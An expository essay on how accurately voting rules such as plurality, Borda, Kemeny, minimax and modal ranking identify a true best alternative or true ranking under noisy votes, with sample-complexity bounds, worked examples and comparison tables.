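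If we only want the winner, it doesn't matter that plurality cannot order the worst alternatives. Among the votes that rank either the best or the second-best alternative first, the best is first in a share 1/(1+phi), which equals p. In a head-to-head vote between the two, each voter also prefers the best with probability p. Plurality's only disadvantage in comparing these two is that it ignores the votes that rank another alternative first.

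Plurality uses a share (1-phi^2)/(1-phi^m) of the votes to compare the top two alternatives. With only two alternatives, the share is 1, since plurality is then the same as majority rule. As m grows, the share falls toward 56% at p = 0.6, 33% at p = 0.55 and 8% at p = 0.51. At these limits, plurality needs about 1.8, 3 and 13 times as many votes as a head-to-head comparison to separate the top two equally reliably.

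The other rivals do not change this conclusion. In *Who is in Your Top Three?*, Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019) derive how quickly approval-type rules, including plurality, separate two candidates. If one candidate comes first in a vote with probability s and another with a lower probability t, the chance that the weaker candidate has at least as many first places after n votes is at most (1-(√s-√t)^2)^n. At p = 0.6, the best alternative comes first in at least a third of votes, however many alternatives there are. All the alternatives from the seventh down together come first in less than 9% of votes, so we can treat them as a single weak rival, which leaves six rivals in total. Adding their bounds shows that 266 votes are enough to keep the chance of error to at most 5%, whatever the value of m.

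A similar result holds for Condorcet-consistent rules, though the derivation below uses standard tools and is not a published theorem. Let q be the probability that one vote puts a given rival above the true best. Each vote contributes a factor of √((1-q)/q) if it favours the rival, and the reciprocal if it favours the true best. The product of these n factors is at least 1 whenever the rival wins or ties the pairwise vote. Each factor averages 2√(q(1-q)), so the product averages (4q(1-q))^(n/2). A positive quantity is at least 1 with probability no greater than its average, so the rival wins or ties with probability at most (4q(1-q))^(n/2).

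The value of q comes from a formula in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024). It depends on how many places the rival stands below the true best in the true ranking, but not on m. At p = 0.6 with 148 votes, it gives:

| Places below the true best | Probability q that one vote puts the rival above the best | 4q(1-q) | Bound on the probability that the rival wins or ties |
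|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.960 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.894 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.279 | 0.804 | 0.0000001 |
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.593 | below 10^(-16) |

If no rival wins or ties, the true best is the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet-consistent rule elects it. The error is therefore at most the sum of the last column over all rivals. Since q falls roughly as phi^d for a rival d places down, this sum stays below 0.05 even with infinitely many rivals. Nearly all of it comes from the second-best alternative, so for small ε the number of votes needed is about

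n = 2 × ln(1/ε) / ln(1/(4p(1-p))),

which doesn't contain m.

Exact binomial probabilities reduce the number of votes that suffice from 148 to 69. Even if someone revealed everything about the true ranking except which of the top two alternatives is the best, the best guess would be the one the majority prefers, and it would be right with probability 95% only if there were at least 67 votes. So at this noise level and this target, no rule can save more than two votes over a Condorcet-consistent rule. This limit applies to the Borda count and to the rule that elects the most probable best alternative. The advantage of these two rules over Condorcet-consistent rules must come at lower accuracy, where votes are few or very noisy.

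Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, study the opposite event, in which the truly worst of three alternatives becomes the Condorcet winner. They show that under Mallows noise, the probability of this event falls exponentially with the number of voters. At p = 0.6, their formula implies that each additional vote multiplies the probability by about 0.94, apart from a slowly changing factor. At p = 2/3, they simulated 10,000 profiles for each number of voters and found no such winner with 30 or more voters.

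Their curves are jagged because an even number of voters can tie. With two alternatives and p = 0.6, the better one wins outright with probability 0.733 among nine voters but only 0.633 among ten, who split evenly 20% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the probability with ten voters is also 0.733.

### When more alternatives make the winner harder to find

These results keep phi fixed as m grows, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. In the Mallows model with a fixed phi, adding an alternative is equivalent to placing it at the bottom of the true ranking. The comparisons among the existing alternatives do not change, and the new one seldom has a serious chance of beating the best. Boehmer and colleagues accordingly find in simulations that the best alternative's chance of winning stays roughly constant as m grows under plurality, and apparently also under the Borda and Condorcet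 criteria.

They argue that many real sets of alternatives do not grow this way. In media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and the stages of the Tour de France, the normalised level of disagreement stayed about the same even though the number of alternatives varied widely. In a Mallows model with fixed phi, it would fall towards zero as the number of alternatives grew. Phi is about 0.6 for Spotify charts with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for those with 160. By the bound above, finding the best song with a 5% error would take about 93 votes in the first case and about 480 in the second.

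Boehmer and colleagues therefore recommend a normalised version of the model, which holds the average share of misordered pairs fixed instead of phi. This is more like adding alternatives of random quality, some of which will be close to the best. They show that 1-phi then shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Since delta shrinks at the same rate, the number of votes needed to separate the best from the second best by majority grows as m^2. For plurality, the share of votes headed by either of the two also shrinks as 1/m, so the number needed grows as m^3. The m^2 and m^3 rates follow from the formulas above and are not results in the paper. The original version may still suit cases where the added alternatives are worse, such as ever longer lists of recommended smartphones.

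Whether the number of votes grows with m therefore depends on how many rivals are close to the best alternative. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) studies how many ballots we must sample from an existing election to predict its winner, without assuming a true ranking. The number does not depend on m for plurality, but it grows at least as fast as log m for any Condorcet-consistent rule. A Condorcet winner has to win m-1 comparisons, and in an arbitrary election many of them can be equally close. Under Mallows noise with a fixed phi, only the comparisons with the few rivals ranked just below the best are close.

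Even more votes can be needed when voters have little information. In *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2012) study a model where each voter receives only a limited signal about which option is correct. They show that plurality can still find the correct option, but that any method needs a number of voters that grows at least as the cube of the number of options.

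### Accuracy with few votes

When there are too few votes for the majorities to be reliable, the choice of rule visibly affects accuracy. Procaccia and colleagues simulated Mallows votes, with 10,000 runs for each point on their graphs, and checked how often each rule's shortlist contained the truly best alternative. They compared the Borda count with Kemeny, minimax, Copeland, plurality and approval voting. With 10 alternatives, 10 voters and p = 0.55, Borda led by a large margin and nearly matched their estimate of the optimal accuracy. The result was similar with 20 alternatives, 100 voters and p = 0.505. With 10 alternatives, 10 voters and p = 0.6, Borda still led, but by less.

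These elections are very difficult. The argument about the top two alternatives implies that, on average, no rule can name the true best more than 62% of the time with 10 voters at p = 0.55, or more than 54% with 100 voters at p = 0.505. Even at p = 0.6, the limit with 10 voters is 73%. Procaccia and colleagues remark that most methods achieve excellent accuracy there, which can only be true of shortlists with several members. They also chose values of p at which the accuracies were not close to 0 or 1. The simulations therefore show that Borda is the better choice when the evidence is weak, as the high-noise theorem predicts, but not that it has a large advantage in general.

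List and Goodin compared rules on votes from a different noise model with three options. Each voter fills the first place by a random draw, with fixed probabilities for the three options, and then fills the second place by drawing from the remaining two in the same proportions. If the correct option has probability 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, it wins outright this often:

| Voters | Plurality | Condorcet winner | Borda | Instant-runoff | Coombs |
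|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.9% | 51.4% | 50.5% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| 31 | 58.1% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| 51 | 66.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 73.7% | 75.5% |
| 71 | 72.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 81.5% |

(Coombs's rule works like instant-runoff voting, but eliminates the option with the most last places. A separate table in the paper gives it 77.5% with 51 voters, which doesn't fit the trend.)

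List and Goodin conclude that with about 50 voters or more, these rules are nearly equally good at finding the truth, so we can choose among them on procedural grounds. This is fair for every rule except plurality. With 51 voters, plurality fails 33% of the time and the others about 25%. Even with 71 voters, plurality is less accurate than the Condorcet criterion with 51. The reason is the same as under Mallows noise. When plurality compares the correct option with a given rival, it uses only the 70% of votes headed by one of the two. The correct option heads 4/7 of these, the same share it wins in a pairwise vote, but the pairwise vote also counts the 30% of votes headed by the third option. Plurality therefore needs about 1/0.7 = 1.4 times as many voters.

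The difference between Borda and the Condorcet criterion is harder to interpret. List and Goodin count an election as a failure if it has no Condorcet winner, which happens about 4% of the time with 51 voters. A Condorcet-consistent rule would still elect somebody in most of those elections, sometimes correctly. Borda leads by 2 percentage points, so a rule that chose correctly in half of those elections would roughly match it, even before counting Borda's own ties.

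The gaps between the rules also depend on how much voters know. If the correct option has probability 0.51 and the others 0.25 and 0.24, then with 51 voters plurality succeeds 97.2% of the time, the Condorcet criterion 99.1% and Borda 99.4%. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, every rule succeeds less than 38% of the time.

Asking for slightly more information than a single favourite can make a large difference. Garg and colleagues find that under Mallows noise, it can be best to ask each voter to approve their favourite half of the candidates, even if there will be only one winner. In one of their real datasets, 400 voters naming a single favourite identified the eventual winner with probability 80%. When each voter named two, the probability was 99.9%. (The eventual winner is the one that unlimited votes of the same kind would elect, which need not be the best candidate.)

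### Counting questions instead of votes

So far each vote has been a complete ranking, which takes a lot of work when there are many alternatives. If we ask voters for single comparisons instead, finding the best alternative under Mallows noise takes on the order of (m/delta^2) × log(m/(ε delta)) comparisons, according to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods that learn from pairwise choices. This number grows slightly faster than m, while one complete ranking contains m(m-1)/2 comparisons.

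Another option is to ask voters for their favourite, then their second favourite, and so on, until the answers determine the winner. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, compare the number of questions an algorithm asks with the smallest number that would have been enough in hindsight. The worst-case ratio between the two is 2 for plurality and at most proportional to √m for the Borda count. For every Condorcet-consistent rule, it grows at least in proportion to m. It never has to grow faster than that, because asking every voter for a complete ranking keeps it at most proportional to m.

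The proof constructs an election in which just under half of the voters rank w first and c second. Nearly all the others put these two in the last two places, and only two of those voters have w above c. Their votes make w the Condorcet winner, but if they also had c above w, c would win instead. Because they could be any two voters in that group, an algorithm must in the worst case question nearly half the electorate almost to the end of their rankings, which takes about nm/2 questions. Someone who knew where to look would need only on the order of n + m questions.

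This is a worst case over all possible profiles, and Mallows noise rarely produces anything like it. If we read a vote from the top down until we reach the true best alternative, we know how it compares with every rival, because all the unnamed ones must be below it. By a formula in Boehmer and colleagues, the average position of the true best in a vote is less than 1/(1-phi). At p = 0.6, each voter therefore gives fewer than three answers on average, however many alternatives there are. Real elections also seem to be much easier than the worst case. On at least 7,000 real profiles for each rule, Shah and Yu found that an algorithm that stops questioning voters once they have named every possible winner typically asked about twice the minimum number of questions. The ratio did not clearly rise with m and was similar for Copeland and minimax.

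## When uneven noise makes consistent rules disagree

Under Mallows noise, voters are more likely than not to order any given pair correctly, so with enough votes the majority is right about every pair. Real voters may find some pairs much harder than others, and most of them may order a few pairs wrongly. Condorcet-consistent rules can then elect different winners, however many people vote.

### What the majorities converge to

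Suppose voters draw their votes independently from the same noise model. By the law of large numbers, as the number of voters grows, the share of votes that put x above y approaches the probability that a single vote does so. With enough votes, a Condorcet-consistent rule is therefore very likely to elect the alternative that beats every rival in these limiting shares, if there is one.

| Limiting majorities | What Condorcet-consistent rules elect, given enough votes |
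|---|---|
| The true best beats every rival | They all elect the true best |
| Another alternative beats every rival | They all elect that alternative, and they are all wrong |
| No alternative beats every rival | They may elect different alternatives, and more votes may not bring them together |

The same proof covers the first two rows. Let w be the alternative that beats every rival in the limit, whether or not it is the true best, and suppose its expected margin over each rival is at least a share delta of the votes. By the Hoeffding bound from the previous section, w loses to or ties a given rival with probability at most exp(-n delta^2/2). There are m-1 rivals, so w fails to be the Condorcet winner with probability at most (m-1) × exp(-n delta^2/2), which tends to 0 as n grows. Whenever w is the Condorcet winner, every Condorcet-consistent rule elects it.

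The wrong alternative can win even when the true ranking is the most likely vote. In this example, the true ranking is abc, and each voter votes abc with probability 0.4, bac with probability 0.3 and bca with probability 0.3. Voters order 70% of pairs correctly on average, but each puts b above a with probability 0.6 and always puts b above c. With an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner, which is a if more than half vote abc and b otherwise. The probability that a wins is 0.4 with one voter, 0.247 with 11 and 0.021 with 101. All Condorcet-consistent rules agree in all these elections, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

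### Uneven noise that does no harm

The truly best alternative wins in the limit of many votes as long as voters are right more often than not on each pair that includes it. They can be right 51% of the time about one rival and 95% about another, and mostly wrong about how the other alternatives rank among themselves. The best alternative therefore still wins in the limit when accuracy rises with distance in the true ranking, although the Kemeny ranking is then no longer the most likely one.

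In Young's example with 60 votes, if voters are right with probability 0.60 about neighbours and 0.65 about alternatives two places apart, the most likely ranking puts the Condorcet winner second. Multiplying all the votes by ten does not change this, but a large electorate is very unlikely to vote in those proportions. With 600 votes and 60% accuracy, the better of two neighbours gets 360 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The enlarged example contains two results of 310 to 290, which is more than four standard deviations from that average. As votes accumulate under this noise, the Condorcet winner is increasingly likely to be the truly best alternative.

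Voters can also differ in competence, and some may be worse than chance, as in the two-option model of *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026). As in the jury theorem, their average accuracy only needs to stay above one half. With several rivals, it must exceed one half for each rival separately, so high accuracy about b does not make up for accuracy below one half about c.

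Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, study voters who rank alternatives by noisy estimates of their true quality. The estimates are normally distributed around the true quality, and some may be much less precise than others. If a is truly better than b, a's estimate minus b's is also normally distributed, with a positive mean, so it is positive more than half the time however imprecise the estimates are. In the limit of infinitely many voters, all the pairwise majorities are therefore correct. Every pairwise-majority consistent rule then recovers the true ranking, but many positional scoring rules do not.

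Plurality can pick the wrong alternative when voters judge some alternatives more accurately than others. Suppose a has quality 0, which every voter knows exactly. The qualities of b and c are -0.1 and -0.2, and voters estimate each with a standard deviation of 1. Then a beats b with 54% of the votes and c with 58%, and b beats c with 53%. But b comes first in 37% of votes, c in 32% and a in only 31%. Plurality counts only first places, so a loses a vote whenever a voter overrates either b or c enough to rank it above a.

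The same model allows some dependence between votes. Conversations between pairs of voters produce estimates, and each voter takes a weighted average of the estimates from several conversations, so two voters who talk to each other share some evidence. Pairwise-majority consistent rules are still accurate in the limit, provided no voter puts too much weight on one conversation. Voters with few conversations share evidence with few others, and those with many average so much evidence that they are seldom wrong. The result assumes that the conversations are independent of one another, so it does not cover cases where everyone reads the same misleading newspaper.

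### Noise that decreases with distance

In practice, nobody knows the probability of a correct judgement on every pair. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore look for a general condition under which all the majorities are right. They call a noise model monotonic with respect to a distance if rankings closer to the true one are more probable and rankings at equal distances are equally probable. Mallows noise is monotonic with respect to the Kendall tau distance, but the definition allows the probabilities to fall at any rate as the distance grows.

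They also consider the footrule distance, which is the total number of places the alternatives have moved, and the maximum displacement distance, which is the largest number of places any one alternative has moved.

Any distance-monotonic noise is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The voter draws a radius at random, then picks at random from all rankings within that distance of the true one. For three alternatives with the true ranking abc, Mallows noise at p = 0.6 works out as follows:

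| Radius | Rankings within it | Probability of this radius | Share of these rankings with a above b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | abc | 9/95 | 1 |
| 1 | abc, acb, bac | 18/95 | 2/3 |
| 2 | All except cba | 20/95 | 3/5 |
| 3 | All six | 48/95 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives (9 + 12 + 12 + 24)/95 = 57/95, or 0.6, as it should.

A distance is majority-concentric if, for every pair and every radius, at least half of the rankings within that radius order the pair correctly. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if a distance is majority-concentric, every pairwise-majority consistent rule is accurate in the limit under every noise model that is monotonic with respect to that distance. They also prove that if the distance is not majority-concentric, at least one such rule fails under at least one such noise model.

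The two-step procedure shows why both directions hold. If the distance is majority-concentric, at least half of the rankings within every radius put any given pair in the correct order, and radius 0 contains only the true ranking, so the overall probability of the correct order is above one half. If the distance is not majority-concentric, most rankings within some radius put a certain pair in the wrong order. A noise model that draws this radius almost every time is still monotonic, but it makes the majority wrong about that pair.

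When this happens, the majorities may form a complete but incorrect order, which every pairwise-majority consistent rule must return. Or they may form a cycle. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), which calls this requirement majority-consistency, notes that it does not constrain the outcome when there is a cycle. Some rules that satisfy it may then return the true ranking while others do not.

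The Kendall tau, footrule and maximum displacement distances are all majority-concentric. Under each, exchanging two alternatives that a vote ranks in the correct order never brings the vote closer to the true ranking. The exchange always increases the Kendall tau distance, but it can leave the other two unchanged. For example, if the true ranking is abc, exchanging b and c turns the vote bca into cba, and both votes have a footrule distance of 4 and a maximum displacement of 2.

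A distance fails the condition if it treats rotating a ranking as a small change. Suppose bca and cab are at distance 1 from abc, and the other three rankings are at distance 2. Two of the three rankings within radius 1 then put c above a. If voters choose abc with probability 37%, bca and cab with 30% each, and the other three with 1% each, the noise is monotonic, but a beats b with 68% of the votes, b beats c with 68%, and c beats a with 61%. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie in the limit. Minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze elect a, the true best, because c's majority over a is the narrowest. So most familiar rules can still succeed when the theorem's condition fails.

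### Finding the winner requires less

If we only want to find the true best alternative, the condition on the distance has to hold only for pairs that include it. Suppose the true ranking is abc. The rankings acb and cba are at distance 1 from it, and the other three are at distance 2. Each vote is abc with probability 38%, acb or cba with probability 28% each, and each of the others with probability 2%. The majority puts c above b by 58% to 42%, so every pairwise-majority consistent rule wrongly returns acb. But a beats each rival with 68% of the votes, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects the true best.

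Plurality is another example. Caragiannis and colleagues leave out two well-known distances because plurality cannot recover the true ranking under them. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps that turns one ranking into the other, where the swapped alternatives need not be adjacent. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which the rankings differ. Suppose there are three alternatives and the true ranking is abc. Under both distances, acb, bac and cba are equally far from abc, while bca and cab are farther away, at the same distance as each other. Alternatives b and c then come first equally often, so plurality can order them only by chance. But a comes first more often than either, so plurality still elects the true best.

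In this three-alternative case, both distances are majority-concentric, so pairwise-majority consistent rules recover the whole ranking. But Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove in *Modal Ranking* that no pairwise-majority consistent rule does so under every distance. The next section discusses the rule they propose instead, which does not rely on majorities.

### A thousand votes and three different results

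With four alternatives, even rules that use margins can disagree permanently. The following example is constructed to show this. The true ranking is abcd, and 1,000 voters cast these votes:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 220 | abcd |
| 180 | dabc |
| 176 | cabd |
| 154 | bcad |
| 144 | dcab |
| 126 | dbca |

Two kinds of mistake produce these votes. Among a, b and c, 40% of voters have the correct order, 32% overrate c and move it to the front, and 28% underrate a and move it to the back. Independently, 45% of voters overrate d and put it first, while the rest correctly put it last.

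Neither mistake about a and c is made by a majority of voters, but both put c above a. Together they make 60% of voters wrong about that pair, so c beats a by a margin of 200 votes. The other majorities are all correct. Alternative a beats b with 72% of the votes (a margin of 440), b beats c with 68% (360), and a, b and c each beat d with 55% (100).

There is no Condorcet winner, and the rules give different results:

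| Rule | What it counts | a | b | c | d | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Margins contradicted by the best ranking with this alternative first (smallest wins) | 200 | 440 | 360 | 500 | a |
| Tideman's simplified Dodgson | Sum of losing margins (smallest wins) | 200 | 440 | 360 | 300 | a |
| Dodgson | Swaps needed (fewest wins) | 101 | 221 | 181 | 153 | a |
| Minimax | Margin of the worst loss (smallest wins) | 200 | 440 | 360 | 100 | d |
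| Young | Voters removed (fewest wins) | 200 | 440 | 360 | 100 | d |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten (most wins) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tie of a, b and c |

Ranked pairs also elects a. It locks a over b and b over c, skips c over a because that would complete a cycle, and then locks the three wins over d. Schulze's method ranks a above c because the chain from a to c through b has strength 360, compared with 200 for c's direct win over a. Both methods and Kemeny's rule return the true ranking, abcd, even though a majority wrongly prefers c to a.

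Minimax elects d, the truly worst alternative, because d's three losses are all narrow. Young's rule also elects d, because removing 100 of the voters who rank d last ties all three of d's comparisons at once. Dodgson's rule does not elect d, because each swap changes only one comparison, so d needs separate swaps for each of its three losses.

More votes do not resolve the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 new voters draw their votes with these probabilities. By a normal approximation, minimax elects d in about 99% of such elections, and Kemeny's rule elects a in more than 99%. With 10,000 voters, both results are practically certain. Having some voters choose their rankings completely at random would not help either, since this would shrink all the expected margins by the same proportion.

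The same votes could come from other true rankings under different noise, so the example does not show that Kemeny's rule is always better than minimax. If the true ranking were bcad, the 72% majority for a over b would be the wrong one, and Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze would all elect the third-best alternative. If it were dabc, minimax and Young's rule would be right and the other rules wrong. Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze succeed when the true ranking is abcd because the misleading majority is the narrowest one in the cycle. That is likely if voters are about equally good at every comparison, but it may not hold if they are much more easily misled about some pairs than others.

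### Which assumption of the theorem fails

The theorem about majority-concentric distances does not apply here because the noise is not monotonic with respect to any distance that Caragiannis and colleagues allow. They assume that renaming the alternatives leaves distances unchanged. Renaming d as a, a as b, b as c and c as d turns dabc into abcd and abcd into bcda. So dabc and bcda must be equally far from abcd, and distance-monotonic noise would make them equally probable. But 180 voters cast dabc, and nobody casts bcda.

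We can drop this assumption and consider only the case where abcd is the true ranking. *Modal Ranking* gives a construction that then makes the noise monotonic by setting the distance between two different rankings equal to the difference between their numbers of votes, with a minimum of 1. From abcd, the distances are 40 to dabc, 44 to cabd, 66 to bcad, 76 to dcab, 94 to dbca, and 220 to every ranking that received no votes. More distant rankings are always less common, but the distance is not majority-concentric, because three of the five rankings within distance 76 of abcd (counting abcd itself) put c above a.

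So even if the true ranking is the most common vote and other votes become rarer with distance from it, that is not enough when the nearby rankings put the same pair in the wrong order.

### One large error or two smaller ones

Kemeny's rule can also disagree with ranked pairs and Schulze. Suppose that 82 voters rank four alternatives, with these margins:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| b over a | 20 |
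| a over c | 18 |
| a over d | 16 |
| c over b | 14 |
| d over b | 12 |
| c over d | 2 |

(Such votes exist. The two votes xyzw and wzxy cancel on every pair except x and y, so we can build up each margin separately.)

The majorities form three cycles: b over a over c over b, b over a over d over b, and b over a over c over d over b. All three include b's majority over a, so Kemeny's rule can break them by contradicting that one majority, for a penalty of 20. Keeping it would mean contradicting the majorities of c and d over b, for a penalty of 14 + 12 = 26. The Kemeny ranking is therefore acdb, and a wins.

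Ranked pairs first locks b over a, the majority with the largest margin. It then locks a over c and a over d, skips the two majorities against b, and returns bacd. Schulze's method and minimax also elect b. As before, the disagreement would persist in a larger electorate with the same expected proportions.

Which rule finds the true best alternative depends on where voters make their mistakes. If one pair is deceptive, the true ranking could be acdb, with only the largest majority wrong. If voters tend to slightly underrate b against c and d, it could be bacd, with two smaller majorities wrong. Under Mallows noise, acdb is more likely because it requires fewer individual errors. When the noise is uneven, that count may be a poor guide, since errors are more likely on a deceptive pair than on an easy one.

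### When the truth itself is a cycle

So far the disagreements have come from mistaken votes about a true ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues study disagreements in a model where the correct comparisons may themselves form cycles. Voters still submit rankings, and a ranking becomes less probable by a factor of phi for each pair on which it disagrees with the correct comparisons.

The main example has five alternatives arranged in a circle, each truly better than the next two and worse than the other two. The circle looks the same from every position, so all five have equal expected scores under any rule that treats them alike. In an election, random variation breaks the tie. This variation is proportional to the square root of the number of votes, and its pattern across the pairs settles into a fixed distribution as votes accumulate. The probability that two rules break the tie differently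 therefore need not fall to zero.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that for any number of alternatives from five upwards, there is a cyclic truth for which Kemeny's rule and the rule that elects the most probable best alternative when the truth may be cyclic do not converge. Whatever the value of phi, the probability that their winners differ stays above some fixed positive level as votes accumulate. Even on these votes, the rule that elects the most probable best alternative under a true ranking agrees with Kemeny's rule in the limit. This is because the gaps between different rankings' total disagreements with the votes usually grow, so one ranking ends up far more likely than all the others.

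They measured the size of the effect on simulated votes from the five-alternative circle, with phi set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For each value, they generated 1,500 profiles at every electorate size from 100 to 2,000 voters, in steps of 100. Computing the exact probabilities would have involved extremely small numbers, so they replaced the rule for a cyclic truth with Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule, which they proved agrees with it in the limit. The experiment therefore compares two Condorcet-consistent rules.

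Tideman's and Kemeny's rules elected different alternatives in about 30% of profiles at phi = 0.1 and phi = 0.5, for most electorate sizes. With 1,500 profiles, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a substantial decline in disagreement with more votes would have been visible. By contrast, the two rules agreed in all 10,000 profiles of votes simulated from a true ranking.

At phi = 0.9, the rules differed in only about 10% of profiles, which is probably not the limiting value. The expected margin on each pair is, to first order, about 1.8% of the votes, or 35 out of 2,000. Random variation in a margin is about 45 votes, so even the largest electorates in the experiment often had majorities that did not match the circle. Some of those electorates would have had a Condorcet winner, which both rules elect.

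There are two reasons not to read these disagreements as failures to find the truth. First, no alternative on the circle is truly better than all the others, so neither rule can elect the true best. Second, the case that Tideman's rule picks the most probable best is weaker for these votes, because the formula that leads to the rule treats the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 as fixed. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* points out that this constant depends on the truth if the truth may be cyclic but votes must be rankings. With three alternatives and phi = 0.1, it is 1.221 if the truth is a ranking but 0.33 if it is a cycle. The measured rate of disagreement does not depend on whether Tideman's rule picks the most probable best.

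### Telling lasting disagreements from small-sample ones

Rules can also disagree because there are few votes. Suppose each vote ranks the truly best alternative above each of three rivals with probability 0.55. In a small electorate, chance can easily reverse one of those majorities and create a cycle, and the rules may then elect different alternatives. By the bound at the start of this section, the probability that the truly best alternative is not the Condorcet winner is at most 2% with 1,000 votes and 0.014% with 2,000, so Condorcet-consistent rules disagree with at most that probability.

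The margins in a cycle help show whether it arose by chance. If voters are more likely than not to be right about every pair, at least one majority in any cycle must be wrong by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given pair has a wrong majority with a margin of M or more is at most exp(-M^2/(2n)). In the thousand-vote example, the narrowest majority in the cycle has a margin of 200. Even allowing for all six pairs, a wrong majority that large would occur by chance less than once in 80 million elections. So either the voters are systematically misled about some pair, their votes are not independent, or the truth is not a ranking.

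The 13-voter cycle from the first section does not support that conclusion, because its narrowest margin is a single vote. If that cycle was due to chance, a few hundred more votes from the same source would probably remove it. In the thousand-vote example, more votes would only confirm the cycle, and choosing between a and d requires some knowledge of which comparisons mislead people.

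## Methods for noise that misleads majorities

When most voters are wrong about an important pair of alternatives, extra votes only make the wrong majority more certain. To cope with this, a method has to use information that the pairwise counts leave out, such as how often people submit the same complete ranking, or which voters are reliable. Each method needs its own assumptions, and some methods fail where ordinary Condorcet-consistent rules succeed.

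### Modal ranking

The modal ranking rule, which Caragiannis and colleagues proposed in 2014, returns the ranking submitted by the most voters. In the thousand-vote example, it returns abcd, the true ranking, which has 220 votes against 180 for the runner-up, dabc. By a normal approximation, abcd would also come first in about 97% of new samples of 1,000 votes.

The rule can be right when every Condorcet-consistent rule is wrong. In an example from the paper, the true ranking is bac. Four ninths of the voters report it, three ninths report abc and two ninths report acb. Alternative a is the Condorcet winner because five ninths rank it first, but bac is the most common vote.

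Modal ranking is accurate in the limit whenever the true ranking is the single most likely vote. This condition holds in every noise model that is monotonic with respect to some distance, because only the true ranking is at distance zero from itself. The main theorem is that almost no other generalised scoring rule has this guarantee. In a generalised scoring rule, each vote adds a fixed list of numbers to running totals, and the result depends only on the order of the totals. Kemeny, Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs, instant-runoff voting and all positional scoring rules are generalised scoring rules.

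The theorem also requires that a rule have "no holes", meaning that if it returns the same ranking for almost all vote shares very close to a profile's, it must return that ranking for the profile itself. A generalised scoring rule without holes is accurate in the limit under all distance-monotonic noise, for all distances, exactly when it returns the most frequent ranking whenever there is a single most frequent one. A separate theorem shows that with three or more alternatives, no pairwise-majority consistent rule has this accuracy guarantee, whether or not it is a generalised scoring rule.

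The proof that the rule is unique starts with any profile that has a single most frequent ranking r. If noise produces votes for each ranking in the same proportions as that profile when r is the truth, then some distance makes the noise monotonic, by the construction in the previous section. A rule that is accurate in the limit must therefore return r for large samples of such votes, whose shares scatter closely around those of the profile. By the no-holes condition, it must then return r for the profile too. Since the proof uses a distance chosen to fit each profile, a rule can fail the test because of noise that nobody would expect in practice.

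Modal ranking fails when the true ranking is not the most common vote, which can happen even if all the pairwise majorities are right. In the earlier example, where voters know the quality of a exactly but not that of b or c, the majorities give the true order, abc. But only 16% of voters report abc, while 27% report bac, so modal ranking returns bac.

Modal ranking also needs far more votes than pairwise-majority consistent rules. Under Mallows noise with ten alternatives and p = 0.6, the true ranking is more likely than any other vote, but its probability is only 1 in 4,235. Among 1,000 votes, there is a 79% chance that nobody casts it, in which case modal ranking cannot return it. Nine other rankings differ from the true one by a single swap of neighbours, and each is two thirds as likely. By a normal approximation, modal ranking needs about 350,000 votes in total for the true ranking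 to appear more often than each of these nine with probability 95%. About 160 votes are enough for any pairwise-majority consistent rule. Each additional alternative nearly triples the number that modal ranking needs.

The rule needs so many votes because it treats rankings that differ by one swap as completely different answers. In small electorates, this can also make an alternative fall in the result when voters rank it higher. With 5 votes for abc and 4 for acb, the rule returns abc. If two of the abc voters move b to first place, acb becomes the most common vote, and b falls from second place to third.

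### Weighting voters by skill

If some voters are much more accurate than others, counting them equally wastes information. Suppose that a and b are equally likely to be the better alternative, and that voters err independently. A vote for a from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of a by p/(1-p), and a vote for b divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The more probable alternative is therefore the one whose supporters have the greater total weight, where each voter's weight is

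w = ln(p/(1-p)).

Three voters with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405, so the expert outweighs the other two combined (0.811). An unweighted majority is right with probability 0.792, while the weighted vote always follows the expert and is right with probability 0.9. It would take six voters with accuracy 0.6 to outvote the expert.

When voters compare alternatives a and b, a voter who picks the better one with probability p gets weight ln(p/(1-p)). This weight is zero when p = 1/2 and negative when p is lower, so a vote for a from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for b. On average, a voter contributes (2p-1) × ln(p/(1-p)) to the correct side, which is positive for every p except 1/2. So if we know each voter's accuracy on a pair, even the votes of a misled majority help us find the better alternative.

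The same weights apply to rankings if each voter has their own level of Mallows noise. The most likely ranking is then the one with the fewest disagreements with the voters, after multiplying each voter's disagreements by their weight w. This is a weighted version of Kemeny's rule. The rule puts first any alternative that beats every rival by total weight, but not necessarily one that beats every rival by number of voters.

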